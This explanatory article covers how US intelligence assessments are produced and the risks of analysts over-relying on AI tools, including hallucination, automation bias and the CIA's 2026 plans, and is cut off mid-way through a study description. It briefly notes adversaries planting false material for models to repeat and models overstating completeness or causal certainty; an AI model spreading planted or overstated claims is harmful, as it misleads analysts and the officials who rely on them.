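# Over-reliance on AI tools in intelligence analysis

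## How is an intelligence assessment made, and where do AI tools enter?

Intelligence analysts turn secret and public information about foreign powers, groups and events into judgments a government can use. In the United States, the agencies that do this work make up the intelligence community, which includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Since about 2023, these agencies have been adding generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to the programs their analysts use to search, summarise and draft. Critics worry that analysts will come to trust these tools too much. How much harm that could do depends a good deal on the stage of the work at which analysts use them.

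In *AI and expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin calls intelligence a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both collecting the information and interpreting it. They can therefore rarely check the result themselves and have to trust the process that produced it.

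### From a question to a finished assessment

In a hypothetical case, a White House official preparing for a summit in six weeks wants to know whether country A will test a long-range missile before then. The question goes to the analyst who covers A's missile forces.

She starts with what the agencies already hold, works out what is missing, and asks the collectors to fill the gaps. Case officers recruit people with access to secrets (human intelligence), satellites photograph the launch site (imagery, or geospatial intelligence), and the NSA intercepts communications (signals intelligence). Other officers gather open-source intelligence from newspapers, social media, commercial satellite pictures and other public sources. Much of this arrives in a foreign language and in quantities nobody could read, so people or programs must translate, transcribe and sort it first.

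Then she searches several thousand items, of which perhaps thirty bear on the question. If the search misses one of those thirty, she will probably never know.

Suppose four items stand out. A photograph shows fuel trucks near the launch pad. In an intercepted call, an officer cancels his men's leave. A recruited source in A's defence ministry reports that the order to test has gone out, and a newspaper in a third country carries the same story. For each item, she asks how the source could know, what the source might want, how old the information is and whether A could have staged it. She takes particular care with the newspaper, because if its reporter got the story from the same ministry official, she has one source, not two. Analysts call it circular reporting when they count one piece of information several times because it reached them through several channels. The defence against it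 is provenance, the record of where a statement came from and what people or programs did to it on the way.

The analyst then forms hypotheses. A may be about to test, it may be rehearsing without meaning to launch, or it may be putting on a show for the satellites to gain leverage at the summit. Analysts have set procedures for this stage, called structured analytic techniques, which are meant to bring assumptions into the open. In one of them, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks which hypotheses each item contradicts. The fuel trucks fit all three hypotheses, so even a striking photograph of them does little to help her choose between them.

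She drafts a page with the main judgment at the top. Her supervisor and the editors review it. Analysts at other agencies then read it in a step called coordination, where they can dispute the wording or record a disagreement. The page goes to the official only after these steps, perhaps in the President's Daily Brief, the morning collection of assessments for the president and a few senior advisers. A reviewed assessment like this is called finished intelligence, to distinguish it from the raw reports behind it. The official sees one page with the word "probably" in it, and almost none of the thirty items or the arguments over them.

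### Why the United States has written standards

The rules for making intelligence assessments grew out of a failed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In a National Intelligence Estimate issued in October 2002, its most formal kind of joint assessment, the intelligence community judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and search teams found no stockpiles of these weapons. Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The National Intelligence University, the community's own college, also faults the estimate as one of several whose drafters used terms of confidence without explaining them.

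That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), by a senior US government analyst, describes how the act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, to make someone answerable for the quality of finished intelligence. Congress also wanted regular evaluations of whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly. ODNI responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It later replaced the directive with a revised version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended.

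The directive contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, and it must draw on all available sources. The fifth standard is that it must meet nine standards of tradecraft, the methods by which analysts weigh sources, reason and show their work. In plain words, the analyst should:

1. describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are;
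2. say how uncertain the main judgments are, and why;
3. keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. weigh alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message first;
7. explain whether the judgment has changed since earlier assessments;
8. make judgments that are accurate, including the difficult ones;
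9. use maps, charts and pictures where they help.

The third is harder to keep than it looks. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that follows a suspected spy and reports that he drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that he drove "evasively" turns this information into a judgment, and the reader can no longer tell what the team saw from what somebody inferred.

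The second standard rests on a distinction between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood concerns the event: how probable is it that A will test the missile? Confidence concerns the basis for that judgment, meaning the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's own grasp of the subject. Anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Conversely, our analyst may think a test likely and yet have low confidence, because everything hangs on one official in a ministry. ICD 203 ties the words for likelihood to ranges of probability:

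| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence has no such scale. To keep readers from confusing the two, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Our analyst would have to write: "Country A will probably test a missile before the summit. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests largely on one source." A hurried reader might otherwise take "low confidence" to mean that a test was unlikely, when she thinks it is likely.

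Every agency must train its analysts in the standards each year and grade a share of its finished products against them. Failures can come to light long after delivery. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds from the previous decade. The agency said the 19 products fell short on tradecraft and political independence. McMahon notes that ICD 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, and he would like ODNI to amend it.

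### What a language model does, and why it makes things up

Most of the new tools contain a large language model (LLM). Developers build one by having a program predict the next word fragment in a very large body of text. After each attempt, they adjust the program's billions of internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more useful and more polite.

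This procedure never checks a sentence against the facts. The output is often true anyway, because true statements are common in the training text and are therefore more likely to be generated. On obscure matters, such as the name of a deputy commander or the date of a minor test, the training text may contain too little to determine the answer, but the model can still produce a sentence that looks like one. The result is a hallucination, a statement or citation without support in the model's sources or in fact, and it reads just like a correct answer. Training can make hallucinations more common if it rewards a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance.

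The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval. A search program looks through a chosen collection, such as the agency's own reports, and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's input. The model composes its answer from those passages and adds citations. Hallucination becomes rarer because the needed facts are now in the input, and the analyst can check the cited reports.

Retrieval does not eliminate hallucination. The search may miss the decisive report or return one that the agency has since withdrawn. The model may also blend two passages or drop a qualification. Suppose a source said he had heard that fuel might arrive on Tuesday. If the model answers that "fuel arrived on Tuesday" and cites that report, the answer is still a hallucination. In practice it is worse than an invented document, because the analyst is less likely to check a citation that points to a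 real report. Retrieval also does not correct for a source who lied. An accurate summary of Curveball's reporting would have repeated his false claims.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or one that the analyst should have checked and did not. Our analyst asks a chatbot to summarise forty reports on the launch site. The summary includes the claim that two independent sources have reported the order to test, and she copies it into her draft. If she had opened the reports, she would have found that the ministry official was behind both. Even if there had been two independent sources, she would still have over-relied, because she should have checked and did not. Over-reliance is therefore hard to count, because many instances produce no error.

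Under-reliance is the reverse, rejecting or neglecting a correct output that would have helped. For example, software that scans satellite pictures flags a vehicle at the edge of the site as a missile carrier. The analyst ignores the flag because the software raised two false alarms last month. This time the flag is correct, and the assessment goes out without the best evidence available. Advice to trust the software less would not have prevented this mistake.

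Automation bias, one possible cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Suppose our analyst has looked at the photograph herself and seen an empty pad, but the software's label reads "launcher present, 94%". She decides that she must have missed something and accepts the label. Speakers at the 2026 *AI+Intelligence Summit* were concerned that an adversary could exploit this tendency by planting false material where a model will pick it up and repeat it in a confident tone, according to the conference's organiser, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

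A separate fault is inappropriate use, which means using a tool for a task that it is not reliable enough to do or that the rules do not support. An analyst who had a translation program's chatbot choose between "likely" and "very likely" would be using it inappropriately even if it chose correctly.

### The tools in use, step by step

Agencies begin using AI soon after collection. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, NSA software identifies speakers and translates from more than 90 languages, and analysts use it to find the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. Ewbank (2024), formerly the CIA's head of digital innovation, lists triage, translation and transcription among that agency's uses of AI. The FBI sorts and ranks incoming tips with AI, McMahon reports. A CIA official told Fortune (2024) that the agency processes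 huge amounts of foreign-language material, including video, with algorithms other than chatbot-style language models. Mistakes in these early steps can be hard to notice later. An analyst who does not read the language has only the translation to rely on, and a call that the software ranked as irrelevant may never reach an analyst.

The best-known AI effort in imagery analysis is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures) to military imagery and video. The Cipher Brief article describes full-motion video analysis, once done by hand, as increasingly automated. It also states that some AI-generated products now go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but gives no example to support this large claim.

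The CIA's open-source branch built a chatbot called Osiris, which summarises large volumes of public material and lets analysts ask follow-up questions. An official told Fortune in 2024 that it was the only large-scale use of a language model that the CIA had disclosed. More has come out since. SCSP lists ChatDIA, a chatbot from the DIA, among the tools that technical teams can bring to military commands in as little as three months. Nover, in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, relays a report that the CIA had spent two years on a chatbot to help analysts understand foreign leaders. That use is closer to judgment than to search. Analysts can compare a summary of a leader's speeches with the speeches themselves, but they have no original to compare with a simulated answer to "what would he do if we moved a carrier?"

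Little public information exists about AI use at the steps where analysts evaluate sources, test hypotheses and draft, and most of it describes plans, which the next part covers. On coordination and approval, the Cipher Brief article mainly notes that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds but then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree, for someone to validate the sources, and for a manager to sign off. Advocates of faster adoption see this wait as a bottleneck, but it also gives a second person a chance to notice a mistake.

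Nearly all of this information comes from officials, former officials, and the companies and institutes connected to them. It is decent evidence that the tools exist, but it includes almost nothing about how often they are wrong or how many analysts use them for which tasks.

### What the CIA announced in April 2026

At the SCSP conference in Washington on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public statement of where the agency is heading.

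The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. A Politico report, available as a repost titled *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (Simple News Channel, 2026), describes the agency as testing 300 projects, including some for processing large datasets and translation. The figure is a poor guide to how far AI has entered analysis, because a project being tested is not necessarily in wide use.

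The second was a forecast. Ellis said that within the next couple of years the CIA would have "AI co-workers", a classified form of generative AI, in all of its analytic platforms to help with basic tasks. Defense One quotes him as promising that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he also said it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Politico's list adds testing conclusions. Key judgments are the sentences at the top of the page that the White House official will certainly read. An analyst who edits a machine's draft of them starts from a position she did not reach herself, and much of what the critics dispute is whether the thinking is then still hers. Ellis also said that within a decade the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that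 carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

The third claim was that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. On this the accounts diverge:

- Defense One has only that the agency used AI to generate the report.
- SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it the first "AI-assisted" report.
- Politico called it the first "autonomous" report, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* made that "fully autonomous", with credit to Politico.
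- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes furthest, with "without human involvement".

None of them quotes Ellis's own words about the report. The strongest versions may not be independent. The Decoder was passing on Politico, and Semafor, writing eight days after the speech, gives no separate source for its phrase. Our analyst would suspect circular reporting. Ellis is on record as saying that the CIA would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", but that was about the future use of AI in general. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Government Executive's version of the Defense One story, also describes humans as still "looped into the process", but it is referring to the AI co-workers, not the report. The coverage therefore supports the claim that AI generated a report. It is unknown whether a person chose the sources,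 edited the text or approved its release.

The meaning of "report" is also uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blogger's account of the speech, describes the report as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. That directorate mostly issues raw reports, which analysts then evaluate. If the blogger heard correctly, the AI may have written up collected information rather than an assessment, which would make the event much less dramatic than the headlines suggested. But this is one weak source, and Politico presented the story as one about analysis.

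In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with commercial suppliers, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). Collins also reports that the NSA plans a new mission centre for AI, as part of a reorganisation due to start in October 2026 and to be fully running in January 2027. Ratcliffe described the CIA's changes in a speech on 30 June, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (CIA, 2026). They include a "data sprint" to make the agency's holdings easier to search and combine, and training for officers in the new tools. He said that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that good intelligence would always need human judgment, but he did not mention the AI-generated report.

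## Who is pushing for AI in analysis, and how could that lead to misuse?

The most vocal supporters of AI in analysis are agency heads, technology officials, vendors, and institutes that study technological competition. Ratcliffe gave his June speech at a summit run by Amazon's cloud business, which sells computing services to the CIA, and spent much of it explaining how the agency had become easier to sell to. The doubters are mostly analysts and people who train them, and they too have interests to defend, namely their jobs and methods.

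### The case for moving fast

Advocates usually cite the volume of data first. In 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article. No workforce can read that fast. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, adds that analysts who collate evidence by hand are liable to miss the item that contradicts their main argument. In the missile example, a program that read all of the several thousand items might find the one report that distinguishes a rehearsal from a launch.

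Time is the next concern. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that the agencies already collect enough information but are limited by how much of it they can interpret and act on before it stops mattering. An excellent page on the missile test is useless to the White House official if it arrives after the summit.

AI might also improve the analysis. Structured analytic techniques take hours, so many analysts skip them when they can. If a program could fill in the grid of hypotheses and evidence in minutes, the analyst could test her judgment whenever new reporting came in. The SCSP report also suggests that language models could weigh large amounts of evidence without picking the items that suit an existing view. This is optimistic, because the same report warns that these models can amplify the biases in their training text. But the basic point is good, and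 it is based on the same standards that the critics want to protect.

Competition with China is another argument for adopting AI. Ratcliffe said he had put emerging technologies "right up there with China" as the CIA's top priority and, according to the CIA text of the speech, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons". The SCSP report recommends that the agencies move quickly because adversaries will use these tools too. This is a strong argument for having the technology and understanding what others can do with it, but a weaker one for any particular use in analysis. For example, if China translates intercepts faster, the United States has a reason to do the same, but no new reason to let a model draft a key judgment.

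The agencies also have commercial rivals. The tradecraft article points out that anyone with a credit card can now buy satellite pictures and some signals data, and that dozens of defence companies are trying out AI-based analysis in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, hoping to sell it to governments. It warns that decision-makers may bypass the intelligence community. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) reports that Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, told a University of Virginia conference that policymakers frustrated by the opacity of intelligence judgments may also turn to their own language models for advice.

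Several insiders conclude that the agencies must change or become irrelevant. Ewbank warned in 2024 of "obsolescence and irrelevance", possibly on a short timeline, though she is partly arguing for the importance of her old department, the CIA's digital directorate. William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, gives much the same warning about the whole intelligence community in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He proposes investments and policy changes, and says that without change the agencies may be obsolete before they know it. His background in analysis makes him harder to dismiss as a technologist who does not understand the work.

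Some go further and expect machines to make the judgments. Galascione's *An Inevitable Future* (2023) raised the prospect of an end to human intelligence analysis and urged readers to start preparing. He wrote it for an internal audience in 2020, before chatbots were capable, and it seems less far-fetched now. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, a program from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. A program that forecasts as well as strong amateurs and never tires would be valuable to any agency. But tournament questions have precise wording, a closing date and an answer that everybody can check. The question about country A meets those conditions fairly well, but "What does A's leader want from the summit?" does not, and a forecaster's record on the first kind of question is little guide to performance on the second.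 Tournament entrants also do not usually face a foreign government that is trying to deceive them.

### The complaint about cautious managers

The SCSP report makes the fullest case for AI in analysis. Its main complaint is that analytic managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. The report admits that the managers' concerns about technical limits and unclear rules were "well-founded at present", but still recommends making "reasoned bets" on what the tools will do in three to five years instead of planning around what they can do now.

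Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the bet that they would improve has gone well. An agency can prepare for the models of 2027 by buying computers and cleaning up its data, but an analyst who relies on a 2024 model as if it were a 2027 model is making a mistake. The report recommends this kind of preparation, and it also tells managers to start automating parts of the work now and to insist that units use AI. A busy manager could easily remember only the advice to automate and use AI now.

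SCSP has an institutional stake in this. Its founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, and its other 2024 report, *Intelligence Innovation*, put rapidly scaling up generative AI first among four priorities for the intelligence community. Companies have more direct interests. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*, which favours adoption, lists what AI firms gain from intelligence work: unusual training data, steady funding for risky research, and an implied government endorsement that impresses banks and hospitals. The report's workshops took advice from private firms on how the agencies should reorganise, and people from those firms suggested that machines could shorten or replace stages where several humans check the same thing.

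### From advocacy to misuse

Critics worry that this campaign will produce bad analysis even if most of its arguments are right. Different critics supply different parts of the reasoning, some of it documented and some guesswork. Roughly, they argue that promises raise expectations, so leaders reward use and speed, while staff cuts remove experienced reviewers. Tools that did well on easy tasks get used for untested ones, and analysts have less time to check the output.

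Some advocates make large promises. Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, claims in *Agentic Warfare* that its kind of system can "deliver every option" before the enemy acts. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, from the CIA's digital directorate, are more careful in *Emergent Intelligence*. They state at the outset that their ideas depend heavily on substantial advances in AI that had not yet happened. It is much less clear that promises like Scale AI's change what analysts believe, since overselling can make people cynical as well as credulous. Participants in the SCSP workshops said that analysts had "tool fatigue" after years of badly introduced software and were reluctant to trust an AI judgment without seeing the data behind it.

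There is better evidence that leaders value speed. In May 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024) reported that the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend". By January 2025, he was praising the CIA chatbot that imitates foreign leaders as an app the agency had deployed in a "cheaper, faster fashion" (Nover, 2025). In his speech, Ratcliffe criticised a culture that had put process ahead of speed. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* quotes him as saying "we have to be aggressive" in the remarks as delivered. He said that buying a new technology used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment, and that the CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. It had made nearly 400 in half a year. He did not say how the agency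 tests whether the products give correct answers.

Government Executive (2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to lift its limits on the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Anthropic has challenged the move in court. Although the dispute was not about analysis, vendors now know they can lose the government as a customer if they restrict what analysts may do with their products.

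None of this shows how individual analysts are affected. The SCSP report recommends rewarding analysts and units that "lean forward" and accepting occasional failure. There is no public evidence that any US agency counts AI use in appraisals. If one did, the critics would have a much stronger case, because analysts would then be penalized for deciding that a tool was wrong for the job.

The Just Security article says that buyouts and early retirements under the Trump administration have reduced the pool of experienced analysts, operators and leaders, but it gives no figures. It treats these losses as a reason to adopt more AI to fill the gaps. A critic would see them as a reason against it, because people who take early retirement tend to be those who know which sources have lied before and which phrases in a draft should worry an editor. A new analyst with a chatbot may produce as many pages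 per week as they did, but she cannot replace them as reviewers of her work.

Agencies could also remove reviewers deliberately. The SCSP report argues that if AI lets analysts check their own sourcing and reasoning, agencies would presumably need fewer layers of management review. This assumes that AI can replace a reviewer's judgment. A program can confirm that every paragraph has a citation, but a reviewer also asks whether the analyst is too attached to her hypothesis. And if one model both helps write the draft and checks it, the same blind spot can affect both steps. The reduction in review is still only a proposal, and no agency has announced cutting a layer of review because of AI.

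There is more evidence that AI is spreading to harder tasks. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* explains that imagery, signals and open-source work adopted AI first because they have plenty of data and measurable results. If software counts aircraft on a runway, for example, a person can check the count. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* reports that the CIA has since added a fourth part to its AI strategy that directly supports its core missions, including analysis. The leader chatbot and the planned AI co-workers are further steps in that direction. Something similar is happening in the military. Insurance Journal (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that revised Pentagon principles on choosing battle targets would let AI initiate an action while humans monitor it, whereas a human now takes the first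 step.

The tools are spreading, but it is harder to say whether they are spreading to untested tasks. An agency could test a leader chatbot thoroughly against past decisions and keep the results secret, and outsiders would not know that the test had happened. Critics can reasonably ask for the results, but the lack of published results doesn't justify assuming that there are none.

The loss of time for checking AI output is the least documented part of the problem, and it matters most. Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, writes in the June 2026 issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* that analysts under time pressure or with heavy workloads may accept AI-generated content uncritically. She gives no data on how often this happens. If reading forty reports takes an analyst eight hours, and checking a chatbot's summary against them takes three, the tool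 saves her five hours. But if her manager assumes it saves eight and gives her another assignment for the afternoon, she loses the three hours she needed for checking, even though nobody told her to skip it.

The critics' argument can hold even if parts of it are false. An analyst with a deadline can misuse a translation tool without encouragement from the director, and staff cuts only make it less likely that someone will notice. An agency could also stay enthusiastic about AI and still avoid most of the harm if it tested tools on each new task and set aside time for checking.

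### What inappropriate use looks like

Misuse takes several forms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

An analyst may give a tool an unsuitable task. The SCSP report suggests asking a model for the ten most likely reasons for civil unrest in a country, and says that for this purpose the answers need to be plausible more than explainable. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but not if the analyst treats the list as a ranking and tells a policymaker that the first item is the most probable, because nothing in the exercise tested the order. An analyst could make a similar mistake with the leader chatbot, by going from rehearsing an argument with an imitation of a president to predicting what the real one will do. At the Virginia conference, Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence executive, said that AI cannot make judgments about values and should play no part in targeting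 decisions or in questions about whether force is justified.

Or she may treat the output as a source. Suppose she asks a chatbot whether A has tested missiles before earlier summits, it answers that A has done so twice, and she cites the answer. The chatbot is only repeating or garbling reports that somebody else wrote, possibly ones she has already counted. The SCSP report proposes treating AI "as a source of intelligence, similar to human sources" where nobody can fully explain its output, with its reliability judged on past performance, spot checks and corroboration. This makes sense for software that detects launchers in photographs and has a known rate of false alarms, as a radar does, but it makes little sense for a chatbot's prose, because each answer may rest on a different mixture of material and a good record on one subject doesn't establish its reliability on another.

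Undisclosed use of AI is harder to detect. Our analyst has a model write the paragraph on alternative explanations and sends the draft up as her own work. Her supervisor assumes that she thought of the alternatives and rejected them for reasons she could defend, so he does not question her about them. The SCSP report's ideal system works almost invisibly and produces drafts that look "as if written by a colleague". That might well persuade analysts to use it, but reviewers would not be able to tell which sentences need the closest look. Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, disclosed his use of AI in an article on the subject in the same June 2026 issue. He describes how a model drafted the text and how he argued with it and rewrote it. He found that it tended to make everything sound slightly more complete than it was. Malphurs has a professional interest in finding that the machine needs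 an experienced supervisor, although he gives it generous credit for helping with comparison and first drafts.

Analysts may also use AI tools that their agency has not approved. If the official system is slow, an analyst might type a question about fuel trucks and a particular launch site into a public chatbot on her phone. Even if she includes nothing marked secret, the company that runs the chatbot now has a record that someone is interested in that site, and she has an answer from a system her agency never examined. Malphurs observes that analysts once needed a programmer or an operator to use a computer, but can now try an AI system in ordinary language. In his view, many institutions are deciding how to govern a tool that has already arrived.

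Finally, a supervisor with twelve drafts to clear before six o'clock may approve work without reading it. An automated check reports that our analyst's page meets all nine tradecraft standards, so he reads only the machine's summary and signs. The page may be good, but the official in the White House wrongly believes that an experienced person has examined it. This can happen even when no AI was used in the drafting, and hurried supervisors were signing things unread long before 2023. AI makes it more tempting, because an automated report that everything is in order looks like a reason to sign.

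The examples of undisclosed use, use of an unapproved tool and approval without reading are invented. No confirmed case of any of them at a US intelligence agency seems to have become public. This could be because staff follow the rules or because agencies keep such cases secret.

### Caution has its own failures

Advocates reply that agencies that hold back AI will also miss things. The SCSP report describes a dilemma: AI may find patterns that no person can verify by other means. Acting on them risks a bad decision, but leaving the AI switched off risks an intelligence failure that the agency could have prevented. A ban can look safe because nobody sees the reports that the software would have found.

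The failures that led to the US analytic standards support both sides. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different agencies held pieces of information that nobody put together in time, and better search across their files might have helped. The 2002 estimate on Iraq relied too heavily on Curveball, which faster analysis would not have fixed. Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at Notre Dame who spoke at the Virginia conference, considers the lessons of Iraq highly relevant to AI, and warned that models tend to favour haste and recent material.

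Caution can produce the misuse it is meant to prevent. If managers ban the approved chatbot, some analysts will use the one on their phones. If the agencies take three weeks to answer a question, the official who asked it may turn to a commercial model, with no access to secret reporting and no reviewer, and over-rely on its answer without any analyst knowing. Hersman said only that this may happen, but it is still a real objection to critics who think that keeping AI out of the agencies keeps it out of the decision.

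The advocates are right that under-reliance is a failure and that managers should have to justify a ban as well as a purchase. But their reply supports some uses far better than others. When a tool finds a report or suggests a hypothesis, the analyst can open the report or test the hypothesis. A false lead wastes perhaps twenty minutes, which is better than missing the one item that mattered. The analyst may have nothing comparable to check if the tool drafts the judgment or clears it for release, and the danger of missing information doesn't justify having fewer people read the draft. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* takes roughly this position. It supports significantly expanding analysts' access to AI, but still ranks the people who ask the questions and master the tradecraft as the most important part of the system.

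## Do people trust AI advice too much, and do trained analysts?

A citation protects an analyst only if she opens the cited report. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied when people check automated aids and when they go along with them, first in fields such as aviation, then in medicine, and most recently with chatbots. They have found plenty of misplaced trust and a surprising amount of misplaced distrust. Very few of their experiments involved intelligence analysts, so conclusions about analysts require some extrapolation.

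### Why people stop checking a good tool

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises an influential 2010 account by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They separated complacency, the tendency to rely on an aid, from bias, the tendency to adopt its advice without independent verification. They explained both by the way people divide their attention. Attention is limited, so when an aid has been right for a while, people shift their attention to other tasks that seem to need it, and they shift more of it when they have more work. On this account, a careful person with six tasks may check the aid less than a careless person with two.

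Some of this trust is sensible. Suppose our missile analyst's summarising tool makes a mistake in one summary out of a hundred, and each summary takes her ten minutes to check. On average, she will spend nearly 17 hours checking for every mistake she finds. If the tool were wrong one time in five, she would find a mistake every 50 minutes and would probably keep checking. Checking therefore feels most pointless with the best tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A better tool may still lead to fewer wrong assessments because it makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

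Researchers divide these errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance, as our analyst did when she accepted the label "launcher present" for an empty pad. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, as when the software misses a half-hidden launcher at the edge of the picture and the analyst never looks there. A language model's summary can lead to either error, because it can contain a false claim or leave out the one report in forty that contradicts the rest. The omission is harder to notice, since a reader can at least see the false claim and might question it. Omissions are also harder to study, and most of the experiments described below measure only commission.

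The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting an AI's claim takes extra work in intelligence analysis too. Our analyst doesn't have to do anything to accept the claim that two independent sources reported the order to test, but to overturn it she must open the reports, trace both back to the ministry official and rewrite her paragraph.

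Accountability can either reduce or increase an analyst's over-reliance on AI. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) notes that people who must answer for their decisions often work harder and decide better, but that guessing what a third party wants can make a decision worse. An analyst who expects her supervisor to ask about her sources has a reason to open them. But if she expects him to ask why she disagreed with the AI, she has a reason to agree with it, because a mistake is safer for her if the AI made it too.

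Older aids gave users a warning light or a number, but a language model supplies several well-written paragraphs of reasons, which Okumura argues makes its advice seem more credible. It also writes about every subject in the same assured voice. How cautiously it answers can vary with the question. Okumura gave four recent models six business scenarios in which figures showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. Each model withheld a causal judgment in at least 91.7% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in at most 18.3% when it called for practical advice. An analyst who asks "What should we tell the White House about these fuel deliveries?" may therefore get a bolder answer than one who asks what the deliveries prove. Okumura did not test intelligence questions, though an agency could easily do so.

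Fluent explanations do not always sway people. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model, and adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, though all but one of the models also did non-trivial harm. Some participants' written reasons suggest that they changed their answer because the AI had drawn attention to one striking cue. The photograph of fuel trucks in the missile case is such a cue. It fits all three hypotheses, but a summary that opened with it could easily make a launch look more likely.

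### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the few large experiments on trust in AI in a national-security setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Japan, South Korea, China, Russia, Sweden, France, Britain and the United States. Each sample represented the country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where the samples covered only city dwellers.

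Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their original choice.

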